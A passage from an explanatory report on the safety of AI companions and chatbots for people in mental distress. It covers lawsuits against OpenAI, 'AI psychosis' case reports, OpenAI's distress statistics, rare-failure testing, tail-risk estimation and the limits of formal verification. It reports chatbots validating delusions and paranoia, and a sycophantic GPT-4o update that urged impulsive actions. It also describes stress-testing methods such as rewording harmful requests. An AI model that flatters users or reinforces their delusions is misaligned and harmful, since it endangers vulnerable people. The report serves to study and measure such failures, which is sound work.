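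On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and promoted or failed to discourage suicide and violence, while OpenAI told parents it was safe. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states share the same lawyers and that their complaints contain large identical passages. The complaints are therefore not eight independent findings that ChatGPT is dangerous. Counting Florida's lawsuit, nine state courts now have many of the same claims to consider in parallel.

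The states want penalties, damages and court orders that would make OpenAI change ChatGPT (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). OpenAI answered that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). All of the incidents may date from before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, but the states say it is far from clear that the current version is any less dangerous (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026).

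These suits rely largely on consumer protection law, so they depend on what OpenAI told the public and what it knew. A court could find that the company misled parents without deciding whether ChatGPT caused any particular death. The cases might be most useful to researchers if they make public internal documents showing how often OpenAI's staff saw dangerous replies.

### What case reports of "AI psychosis" show

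"AI psychosis" is a media term for delusions that appear or get worse while someone is using a chatbot heavily. It is not a diagnosis. In psychosis, a person loses touch with reality, for example by becoming certain that strangers are sending them messages.

Joseph Pierre and colleagues, psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, published one of the more detailed cases. A 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis came to believe she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. Her doctors read the chat logs and found the chatbot had encouraged this belief. She recovered in hospital with antipsychotic medication, but became psychotic again three months later and was readmitted.

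The logs are good evidence that the chatbot reinforced her delusion, but not that she would have stayed well without it. She had been sleeping very little and was taking prescribed stimulants, and either can contribute to psychosis. Before her relapse she had stopped her antipsychotic, restarted the stimulants and kept using chatbots intensively, so the relapse doesn't help identify the cause either.

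Heavy chatbot use can also be an early symptom. Someone who is becoming manic often sleeps less and talks more, and at four in the morning there may be nothing but a chatbot to talk to. In that case the illness caused the long conversations, although the conversations could still have made it worse. A doctor who first meets the patient in hospital will struggle to tell which started earlier.

Even so, cases like this one justify concern, especially because simulated users with psychosis drew some of the most worrying replies in the SIM-VAIL tests. The case reports support the claim that chatbots can worsen delusions in already vulnerable people, but they are much weaker evidence that chatbots make healthy people psychotic.

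People other than the user may also be harmed. Morrin and colleagues describe a 56-year-old man who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, after months of conversations in which ChatGPT appeared to validate his paranoid beliefs about her. A federal judge has refused to dismiss or pause a wrongful death suit over such a killing (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*). He ruled on whether the suit could go ahead alongside related state cases and made no finding about ChatGPT's role.

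### What OpenAI's figures measure

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates the percentage of ChatGPT users who show signs of serious distress. The table converts OpenAI's percentages to numbers of people by assuming 800 million weekly users, the approximate total reported by Dataconomy (2025).

| What OpenAI looked for | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
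|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Later writers have blurred these categories. Diel, Torous and colleagues, for example, describe the 0.15% as users with signs of severe distress "including suicidal ideation and delusion". In OpenAI's post, that figure covers only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and psychosis and mania have a separate figure. Adding the figures together would count some users more than once, because the categories overlap.

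OpenAI also reported that about 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. This definition is broader than the one it used for users, so dividing one figure by the other wouldn't show how many such messages each person sends.

The estimates depend on software that detects rare conversations, so even a low false-alarm rate is a serious problem. If 1,000 in every million users discuss suicidal plans, a detector that finds 900 of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other users will flag 1,899 people. More than half of those will be mistakes. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives, but the post gives no error rates. The detector could also miss people who only hint at their plans, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

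Even a perfect detector would only count people in distress, not show how ChatGPT affected them. Some were suicidal before they opened the app, and some may have felt better afterwards. A crisis line would report a far higher percentage of suicidal users than ChatGPT would, but that wouldn't be evidence that crisis lines make people suicidal.

The figures cover more than a million people a week, so small changes in the quality of ChatGPT's replies could affect many of them.

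OpenAI estimated that, in conversations about suicide and self-harm, its update had reduced the rate of replies that fell short of its standards by 65%. It did not publish the rate itself, so the number of users who still receive such replies is unknown. If 10% of the 1.2 million users had received one each week before the update, the number would have fallen from 120,000 to 42,000. If 1% had, it would have fallen from 12,000 to 4,200.

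The company tested its new model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and reported that it met the company's standards 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. The company chose those conversations because they were likely to go wrong, so the 9% failure rate doesn't show how often suicidal users in general get a bad reply.

### What researchers have counted

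The review by Diel, Torous and colleagues left the frequency of harm unclear, as might be expected from the 119 papers it covered. Thirty-two set out arguments or concepts without new data. Of the 29 that examined chatbots as mental health support, 18 mainly scored chatbot replies to invented users, and only two studied conversations between patients and chatbots. Only seven papers dealt with AI psychosis, a field the reviewers call heavily conceptual and hypothetical.

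One survey in the review suggested that regular users seldom encounter harmful content. That is mildly reassuring, but such a survey could easily miss rare but severe harm, and people experiencing a delusion would not describe the chatbot's agreement as harmful.

The review includes a study that followed 3,843 adolescents over time. Those with more anxiety and depression were more likely to become dependent on chatbots later, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. This is evidence against chatbots being a major cause of anxiety or depression in the average teenager. It provides little evidence about suicide or psychosis, which are much rarer and could affect a small group of teenagers without changing the average.

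The psychiatrist Søren Østergaard and colleagues came closer to counting severe harm. They searched the health records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark for mentions of chatbots, and found 38 patients whose use might have harmed them, often by reinforcing delusions. That is about 0.07%, but the rate is unreliable. It is probably too low, because staff would have had to ask about chatbots and write down the answer. But chatbots may not have harmed all 38 patients, because the researchers had to judge from brief notes whether a chatbot had made anything worse.

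### Why deaths caused and prevented are hard to count

Any claim that a chatbot caused or prevented a person's death depends on whether they would have lived had they not used the chatbot. Nobody can observe that, so even a complete transcript leaves the claim uncertain.

The available stories are also a biased sample. People who believe a chatbot saved them have no reason to go to court, and the families who sue are those who found the conversations and could get a lawyer. Other families may never see the conversations because they can't unlock the phone. Habib's family waited three months for information from the investigators who had his devices.

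The number of stories can reveal little about whether ChatGPT contributes to suicide, because many of its users would die by suicide even if it had no effect, and some of them would have talked to it about their plans. WHO estimates that 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, about nine in every 100,000 people worldwide. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users died by suicide at that rate, roughly 73,000 would die each year, or 1,400 a week. Their real rate may be quite different, since they are not representative of the world's population.

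If ChatGPT raised or lowered that total by just 1%, it would cause or prevent over 700 deaths a year. That is far more than the 33 lawsuits in San Francisco, but it could be indistinguishable from the normal variation in suicide statistics. The lawsuits are therefore consistent with ChatGPT causing many more deaths than have been reported, and also with it saving more people than it harms.

### A study that could count them

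Morrin and colleagues propose linking donated transcripts to health records and having clinicians report suspected cases as they arise. This would replace press reports with cases that a professional has examined, and researchers could see what the chatbot wrote before the patient got worse. The proposal is a sensible place to start and needs no new methods.

But a register of suspected harm would miss people who never saw a clinician, as well as those whom a chatbot helped. Estimating the net rate of harm, which is needed to weigh benefits against harms, would require a comparison group. One option is to invite a random half of a large population to use a particular companion, then use national health records to count deaths and hospital visits for self-harm in both halves. Random selection would make the halves similar at the start, so a difference in deaths would reflect deaths caused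 minus deaths prevented, without anyone having to decide which deaths the companion caused or prevented.

A study that invited half its participants to use a chatbot would have to be very large to detect an effect on self-harm or suicide. If one person in 200 goes to hospital for self-harm each year, researchers would need about 300,000 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% change in that rate. For suicide, at ten deaths per 100,000 people a year, they would need about 15 million in each half. They would need even more in practice, because some people would ignore the invitation and others would use a chatbot without one.

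A company with hundreds of millions of users could reach those numbers more easily. It could randomly assign users to one of two versions of its chatbot, such as one that offers a crisis line early and one that first asks more questions. Clinicians would have to consider both versions equally acceptable, because it would be unethical to give suicidal people one that researchers expected to be worse. With users' consent, an independent team could then compare what happened to the two groups. This would show which version was safer, but not whether either was better than no chatbot.

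Researchers might also study the effects of changes that companies have already made. When Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats, 17-year-olds lost access while 18-year-olds kept it. If self-harm then fell or rose among 17-year-old users compared with 18-year-old users, that would be evidence of the chatbot's effect, provided nothing else changed for only one group. To find out, researchers would need to link the company's records of who used the service with those users' health records, which are currently held separately by health services.

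## Why a companion that is nearly always safe cannot be guaranteed safe

Anyone who recommends a companion to millions of people needs to know how often it will fail. A system can handle nearly every conversation well and still fail many users each week. Showing that such failures are extremely rare takes far more tests than researchers usually run, and nobody can yet prove that they will never happen.

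A safety failure is a reply, or a series of replies, that a clinician would judge likely to worsen a serious risk to the user. The failure rate is the share of conversations of a given kind that contain a safety failure.

### Small rates and large numbers

If a chatbot fails in a share ε of conversations, it will fail in nε of n conversations on average. OpenAI's estimate of how many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning makes a million crisis conversations a week plausible. At that volume, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean about 1,000 failures a week. At 1 in 100,000, the chatbot would handle 99.999% of these conversations safely and still fail in about ten a week.

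If a companion fails in each conversation with probability ε, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in n conversations is 1 − (1 − ε)^n. With a million conversations a week and a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, that chance is about 99.995% each week. A week without a failure would come about once in 420 years.

A person who talks to a companion once a day has 365 conversations in a year. If the companion fails in 1 in 1,000 conversations, the chance of at least one failure that year is about 31%. At 1 in 100,000, it is about 0.4%. Most people's daily conversations are not about a crisis, so their real risk should be lower than the failure rate for crisis conversations suggests.

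An average can also hide large differences between users. Suppose 99% of users never experience a failure, while the other 1% experience one in every ten conversations. The average is still 1 in 1,000, but after a year of daily use 1% of users would have experienced a failure, instead of the 31% expected if everyone faced the same risk. Each person in that 1% would have had about 36 failures. This uneven pattern seems more realistic for some faults, since a chatbot that supports someone's delusion on Monday will probably support it again on Tuesday.

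These sums apply to human therapists too. A million crisis conversations with therapists who failed in 1 of every 1,000 would also produce 1,000 failures, and nobody can guarantee that a therapist will never make a terrible mistake. The lack of a guarantee for a companion therefore does not by itself show that a therapist is safer. It does mean that "nearly always safe" is too vague a description of a product that millions of people use.

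### How many tests it takes

Suppose a tester runs N conversations and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were ε, the chance of finding none would be (1 − ε)^N. This drops to 5% when Nε is about 3, so the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 3/N.

Doctors call this the rule of three. The medical article *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons and credits a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, "If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?" If a surgeon's first 30 patients had no complications, the operation's true complication rate could still be as high as 10%.

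By the same rule, showing that a chatbot fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. Showing that it fails in fewer than 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000. If one test fails, the total rises to about 474,000.

Clinical trials are much smaller than this. About 105 people used Therabot in its trial, so even if none of them had experienced a particular harm, the true rate could still have been as high as 1 in 35. If all 7,401 people in the trials that Sohn's team pooled had used a chatbot without that harm, the limit would be about 1 in 2,500. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises checking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before being reassured by a count of zero. More than half of the trials Sohn's team pooled reported no systematic safety monitoring.

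Simulated tests are larger, but even Mock and colleagues ran only about 1,800 conversations with each chatbot. Passing all of them would show only that a chatbot's failure rate was probably below 1 in 600.

A company could probably afford to simulate 300,000 conversations, but making them resemble real use would be harder. Mock's team built their conversations from 106 basic scenarios, and running each of these 3,000 times would reveal little about other situations. Clinicians would also need 50,000 hours to score 300,000 transcripts at ten minutes each, so in practice an AI judge would do most of the scoring, and its mistakes would affect the result.

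Even a sound result can go out of date. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles safely. Its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but that may no longer hold if conditions change, for example if other drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. People also change how they use a companion, and after three months may tell it things they would never have told it in the first week. If the company replaces the model, the count of safe conversations has to start again.

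### An audit of real conversations

One way to make tests resemble real use is to check real conversations. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) did this with Ash, a therapy chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where most of the team work. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations. Six involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and Ash gave crisis information in all six. Using the rule of three, the team concluded that Ash misses such a case in at most 0.5% of conversations.

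That figure is a share of all conversations, and 99% of the sampled conversations involved no such risk. Ash's failure rate in conversations like theirs matters more to a suicidal user. Six successes out of six are compatible with a failure rate as high as 46%.

The team also had an AI judge search 20,000 conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Clinicians read those it flagged that Ash's separate crisis detector had missed, and confirmed 80 cases. The chatbot itself had given crisis information in 77 of them, and the other three involved self-harm without suicidal intent. Three in 20,000 is a low rate, but it would amount to 150 missed cases in a million conversations. The true number may be somewhat higher, because clinicians did not read most of the conversations that the judge did not flag.

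This is some of the best evidence on how a therapy chatbot behaves in real use, but the low failure rate applies only to Ash, Ash's users and one kind of failure. In a published test with prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, Ash gave potentially harmful answers 6.2% of the time. Ash and all the general-purpose models compared with it did almost perfectly on two other safety tests. A failure rate therefore means little unless we know which conversations it covers and what counted as a failure.

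### Forecasting from the riskiest messages

Most testers record only whether each reply was safe. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) learn more from a small number of tests by estimating the probability that a message will produce a bad reply. One message might do so once in 10,000 tries and another once in a billion. A single test of either would almost certainly produce a safe reply, but the first message is much more worrying.

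The team, most of whom work at Anthropic, then look at how the highest probability grows as they try more messages. If p(n) is the probability for the riskiest message that one would expect to find among n, they assume that, for large n:

log(−log p(n)) = A − B log n

They fit the constants A and B to the ten riskiest messages in the test, then use the formula to forecast p(n) for a much larger number of messages.

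For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 messages produces a bad reply once in a million (10⁶) tries, and the riskiest of 1,000 does so once in 10,000 (10⁴) tries. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. According to the formula, it falls by another third each time the number of messages grows tenfold. The riskiest of 10,000 messages should therefore produce a bad reply about once in 460 tries, and the riskiest of 100,000 about once in 60. A developer could make this forecast without seeing a message that regularly goes wrong.

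Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 messages to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Over a wider range of test sizes, that figure fell to 72%, and the method underestimated the risk about a third of the time.

That is impressive for such a long extrapolation, but a factor of ten is a large error. If the forecast is 1 in 100, the true figure could easily be 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000. The forecast is also based on just ten messages, so a different test set could produce a different forecast. The team never extrapolated by more than a factor of a thousand, and a popular companion may receive far more than a thousand times as many messages as its developer can test.

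The method also assumes that the test messages are a fair sample of what users will send. A company could approximate such a sample by using past conversations, with users' consent. That sample would still miss people who later start using the companion for a new purpose, such as patients referred by a health service.

### Estimating the risk of a single message

To use this method, a developer has to know how likely each message is to produce a bad reply, and measuring that can take thousands of tries when bad replies are rare. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small models 313 harmful requests, such as one for help with a scam email. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests on one try, and to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 tries. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

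These percentages come from harmful requests put to small models, not crisis conversations, so they don't show how often a companion would fail a suicidal user. An AI judge also decided which replies were harmful, and even rare mistakes add up over 10,000 tries per request. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would flag about 63% of requests at least once, even if the model never gave a harmful reply. The judge's error rate was probably lower than that, or Olmo's figure would have been much higher, but some of the 74% may be false alarms.

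Angell and colleagues then estimate these probabilities with far fewer tries, using a method called importance sampling. Pollsters do something similar when they want to learn about a small minority. They interview more of its members than a random sample would contain, then give each of those answers less weight in the national average. Angell's team take replies from an altered copy of the model that behaves badly more often, then reduce the weight of each reply to correct for the alteration. For k replies, the estimate is:

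estimated rate = (1/k) × the sum of h(x) × p(x)/q(x) over all the replies

For each reply x, h(x) is 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The original model writes x with probability p(x), and the altered copy writes it with probability q(x).

Suppose 50 of 500 replies from the altered copy are harmful, and the original model is 1,000 times less likely to write each of them. The original model's estimated rate of harmful replies is then 50 × 0.001 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 replies from the original model would most likely contain no harmful ones.

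The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary tries but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies. The method also worked on 20 leading questions that tested for sycophancy, a problem closer to what goes wrong in companions. The method requires access to the model's internal workings, so OpenAI could use it on ChatGPT but an outside researcher could not.

So far the team have applied it only to replies to single messages. For a whole conversation, they would need a realistic simulated user and have to multiply the ratios p/q for all the replies. If each ratio were either a half or two, the product over 20 replies could range from about a millionth to a million. A few conversations with huge weights could then determine the estimate.

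### Unusual users and unusual wording

Both methods depend on testers starting with the right messages, but the people at greatest risk may write messages few testers would think of. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) points out that chatbots work most reliably on text that resembles their training data. Someone in a manic or psychotic episode may write in a way that is rare in that data, for example by jumping between ideas with no clear connection.

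In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) compared how six models responded to simulated users with the same kind of distress, with and without a delusion. They based the users on 40 real cases. Each user's distress grew until they revealed thoughts of harming themselves or someone else. In one version, the user also had a delusion, such as believing that the AI was a god. The models recognised the distress about equally often in both versions, but some suggested getting help up to 4.5 times less often when the user was delusional.

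The three smallest models supported the delusion in 53% to 61% of their replies, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 did so in fewer than 5%. All six scored below 6% on this measure in the conversations without a delusion, but this is weak evidence that ordinary tests hide the problem, since a chatbot can hardly support a delusion that the user doesn't have. The drop in suggestions to get help is better evidence, because those users needed help in both versions.

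The two best models show that developers can largely avoid this fault. But the study had only about 700 conversations per model, so even no failures would have shown only that a model's failure rate was probably below 1 in 230.

*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) found a similar pattern across 157,054 simulated turns of conversation. Four major models handled moderate scenarios adequately but did very badly in the most extreme crises. If most users are in moderate difficulty, such a model could have an excellent average score and still fail most of the people in the greatest danger.

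Developers can sensibly respond by testing many more conversations with the groups they know to be vulnerable, but this doesn't help with a risk that nobody has thought of. In the Ash audit, one user had invented a code in which shapes and colours stood for self-harm and for how close they were to acting. When they later used the code on its own, Ash's crisis detector did not react. A tester could now add a coded message to the test set, but the next user's code would be different.

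Small changes in wording can also make a harmful reply more likely. Angell and colleagues had another AI reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to trick the model. For one request, Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful reply rose from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000 with the riskiest rewording. Larger models may be steadier, and a cry for help is not a harmful request. Still, the result is a good reason to test each situation in many wordings, since a chatbot that responds well to "I can't do this any more" may not respond well to every other way of saying the same thing.

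### The same fault in every copy

Therapists mostly make different mistakes, whereas everyone who uses the same version of a chatbot is exposed to the same faults.

If 100,000 therapists have one patient each, and each therapist has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving dangerous advice in any given week, about 100 patients will receive such advice every week. If all 100,000 patients instead use one chatbot, it might have a 1 in 1,000 chance each week of receiving a faulty update that makes it give dangerous advice to everyone. In most weeks nobody would receive any, but about once in 19 years all 100,000 patients would. The long-run average is the same, but hospitals could cope much more easily with 100 extra emergencies every week than with 100,000 at once.

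The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 was a real fault of this kind. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI finished releasing it on a Friday, could tell by Sunday that something was wrong, and changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

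OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on its own, including one that trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy under control.

OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to release it. More testing of the same kind would not have helped, because if people like flattery, asking a million of them instead of a thousand only makes it more certain that they like it. The rule of three works only if testers recognise a failure when they see one, and in these tests flattery did not count as a failure.

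OpenAI also had a written rule against this behaviour but still released a model that broke it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that its specification for how models should behave has a whole section on avoiding sycophancy.

One great advantage of shared software is that a company can correct every copy at once. OpenAI fixed this fault within days, whereas retraining thousands of therapists who had learned a bad technique could take years. But someone has to notice a problem before the company can fix it. Flattery was easy to spot because it appeared in ordinary conversations and users complained about it. A fault that affected only people with mania might go unnoticed for much longer.

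Another company's chatbot may have the same faults. Chandra and colleagues repeated part of their test with six models, and all six missed crises that the simulated patient revealed only indirectly. In Mock's test, more than 80% of the chatbots did worse on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse when the teenager pushed back. Developers train their models on similar text and in similar ways, so some shared weaknesses are unsurprising.

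A second check helps less if it tends to fail on the same conversations as the chatbot. Suppose a chatbot fails in 1 in 1,000 crisis conversations, and a separate detector misses 1 in 100. If their failures are unrelated, both will fail in only 1 in 100,000. But a hint that is too subtle for the chatbot may also be too subtle for the detector. In the worst case, the detector misses every conversation that the chatbot mishandles, and both still fail in 1 in 1,000.

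### What a formal guarantee would need

A mathematical proof can cover every case, including those that no tester has thought of. Nobody could check that every pair of even numbers has an even sum, but one line of algebra proves it: 2a + 2b = 2(a + b). Computer scientists have used similar proofs to show that certain programs meet their specifications for every input.

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this approach to AI. They call it Guaranteed Safe AI, and it has three components:

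- **A world model**, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- **A safety specification**, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier**, which provides a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or that the chance of it failing to do so is below a stated limit.

They compare AI today to bridge-building in the 1870s, when about a quarter of new bridges collapsed within a decade. Once engineers understood the theory better, the figure fell below 0.4%. That is a good reason to want a theory, but people are much harder to model than bridges, and no psychologist can calculate how a particular widow will feel when a chatbot mentions her husband.

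A guarantee is only as reliable as the world model behind it. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model has a chance ε of being wrong at each step, the guarantee holds over n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n, so small chances of error accumulate just as they do for failures. If a model of the user had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong on any given day, even a flawless proof would provide only about 69% assurance over a year.

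Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar criticism in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He argues that the proposal doesn't solve the safety problem because "you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the world model matches the world, and he would prefer researchers to work out directly what could go wrong.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the proposal's co-authors, argues that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that the proposal at least states them openly so that other people can check them. It adds that a world model can be reliable without being precise. To keep a machine from overheating, for example, it may be enough to know that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees.

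This is a good answer for machines and power grids. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a similar solution for human behaviour, in which the model allows for a range of possible reactions and the verifier checks that the AI is safe for all of them. But almost any reply a chatbot might write could make someone react badly, so a strict verifier would reject nearly all of them. It would reject silence too, because a suicidal person might take it as abandonment.

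### Why nobody can write the specification

Dalrymple and colleagues themselves use a chatbot to show how hard it can be to write a specification. A company that wants to guarantee its chatbot never gives harmful advice would have to specify what counts as harmful, but that often depends on facts outside the conversation. Telling a frightened woman to talk things over with her husband may be kind, but it may be dangerous if he is violent and she has not mentioned it.

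The company could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful. But researchers have no reliable way to find out what a language model believes, so the company couldn't verify that the chatbot met this requirement. The chatbot could also meet it and still give terrible advice, if it wrongly believed the advice was harmless. People also disagree about what counts as harm. For example, a painful conversation about drinking might upset a patient for a week but help them for years.

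A simpler rule is easier to check but may not protect the user. For example, a company could require its chatbot to give a crisis line's number whenever a user mentions suicide. The chatbot could obey this rule and still agree with the user that their life is hopeless. It could also give the number and end the conversation. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, warn that withdrawing in this way can leave people feeling dismissed and discourage them from seeking help.

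The Ash audit used a rule like this, counting a conversation as a failure if a user was at risk and the chatbot gave no crisis information. In one of the three failures it found, the chatbot calmed a user who had wanted to hurt themselves that morning. The user left positive feedback and wrote that "the urge went away". A clinician might still have wanted Ash to mention a crisis line, but it is far from obvious that the conversation did more harm than good. A few debatable cases like this are a minor problem for an audit, but a formal proof would need a rule that gave the right answer every time.

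Whether a reply is safe depends on its context. "That sounds like a good plan" is usually harmless, but it is dangerous if the user has just described a plan to end their life. Approving every sentence in advance, as the makers of scripted chatbots could, would therefore not guarantee safety, because an open-ended conversation has far too many possible contexts for anyone to list.

In Aquilina and colleagues' study, trained raters agreed closely on whether a reply had directed the user to help, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. They scored only 0.27 on whether it had dismissed the user's emotions. This suggests that some parts of a good reply are easier to define than others. It would be hard to write a formal definition of dismissing emotions when trained people cannot recognise it consistently.

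Critics and supporters of Guaranteed Safe AI largely agree that it is unlikely to make chatbots provably safe. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that nobody should expect a chatbot with a proof that it will never misinform people. The co-author who defends the proposal does not consider it promising for chatbots either, because "natural language is such an open domain that formally specifying safety seems intractable".

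### What better proofs can and cannot do

In 2026, AI systems became able to write long proofs that a computer could verify. This makes it much easier to build a verifier, which used to take experts an enormous amount of work. It helps much less with writing the specification, because a computer can only check a proof of something that people have stated exactly.

The Safeguarded AI programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) illustrates this. ARIA launched it in 2024, with Dalrymple as director, to show that AI could work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees. In November 2025 the programme switched from paying for specialised AI systems to building better tools for writing and checking proofs, because AI was improving faster than Dalrymple had expected. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) gives a firewall as a possible first demonstration.

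By May 2026 the programme had a new director, Nora Ammann, and was focusing first on cybersecurity. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that as proof becomes easier, "the trust base concentrates into the specs" and the assumptions around them, so people need to check those especially carefully. Engineers can specify exactly which traffic a firewall should let through, but no one can yet formally define a safe reply to a person in distress.

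AI might eventually help with this too. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using it to propose specifications and to find cases where two of them conflict. Clinicians could then discuss those cases and refine the specifications. This would probably improve guidelines and tests, even if it never produced a complete definition of a safe reply.

In the meantime, developers can prove how some parts of a companion will behave. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that guarantees can apply to only some modules of a system. A company might prove that its app always displays a crisis line's number when the crisis detector raises an alarm, or that the app never sends transcripts to advertisers. The second guarantee would answer one of the main privacy concerns about companions. But the first would cover only what happens after an alarm, so it would not protect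 a user whose hints the detector had missed.

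## What can be offered instead of a guarantee

Nobody can promise that a companion, any more than a therapist, a medicine or a crisis line, will never fail a user badly. Health services use therapists, medicines and crisis lines because they have some idea how often each one fails, take precautions, and know who is responsible when something goes wrong. A company could offer similar failure estimates, precautions and accountability for a companion, though American and British law rarely requires it to.

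### How often other kinds of help fail

Some patients get worse during therapy. In 2018, Pim Cuijpers and colleagues pooled trials of psychotherapy for adult depression and found that a median of 4% of patients deteriorated in the therapy groups, compared with 11% in the control groups, so therapy seems to prevent more deterioration than it causes. When Mike Crawford and colleagues surveyed more than 14,000 people who had received psychological treatment in England and Wales, about 5% reported lasting bad effects.

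People who answer crisis lines make mistakes too. For a study published in 2007, Brian Mishara and colleagues listened in on 2,611 calls to 14 American crisis centres. They found that helpers did not systematically assess suicide risk and that some of their responses were unacceptable.

*Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a pilot of the therapy chatbot Ash, 5 of 217 users (2.3%) had got worse on the depression questionnaire after six weeks. The apparent advantage over therapy is uncertain because the team excluded people with acute suicidal thoughts or psychosis, and 82 of the 299 people who began the pilot are missing from the count. If ten of those 82 had also got worse, the rate would have been 5%.

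Deterioration is also different from a safety failure, because a patient can get worse despite excellent therapy or recover after dangerous advice. Nobody knows how often therapists give such advice, because their sessions are private. Researchers can get closer to an answer by giving therapists and chatbots the same messages. Hull's team gave ten test messages to Ash without its usual safeguards, and it replied acceptably 87.7% of the time. Therapists averaged 93% in a similar test by Moore and colleagues.

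### What rate to accept

The acceptable rate of grave harm depends on what users would otherwise have. In the earlier formula for average benefit, b − dt − hw, a companion does more good than harm if h, the rate of grave harm it adds, is below (b − dt)/w. Suppose again that users gain one point on the depression questionnaire, a tenth of them miss out on therapy worth five points, and one grave harm counts as much as 2,000 points. The companion is then worth offering if it gravely harms fewer than 1 in 4,000 users a year. If none of them could have had a therapist, the limit rises to 1 in 2,000.

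Doctors already make this kind of judgement. Clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia, causes a dangerous loss of white blood cells in roughly 1 in 100 patients. Its maker withdrew it in many countries after deaths in Finland in the 1970s. In 1989 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it for patients whom other drugs had not helped, on condition that they had regular blood tests. The FDA accepted a high risk because these patients had few alternatives and the tests could catch the problem early. Neither reason would apply to an AI companion for mildly lonely people.

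### Why people may demand more of a machine

People seem to forgive machines less readily than other people. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to rely on it, even if they had seen it outperform a human. If this reluctance is only a prejudice, it is a poor reason to deny someone a useful treatment.

Nicholas Jacobson, who helped develop Therabot, warned an FDA advisory committee against expecting perfection. He compared chatbots to self-driving cars, which are measured against human performance, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025).

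There are better reasons for a stricter standard, however. One fault can affect every user of a chatbot at once. A chatbot's mistakes are also harder to predict. If a therapist handles a subtle conversation about grief well, you can be fairly confident that they would also notice an obvious delusion, but it is risky to assume the same of a language model. And when a therapist fails, the patient usually knows whom to complain about. Committee members worried that nobody had settled whether the developer, the clinician or the patient would be responsible for a chatbot's mistake.

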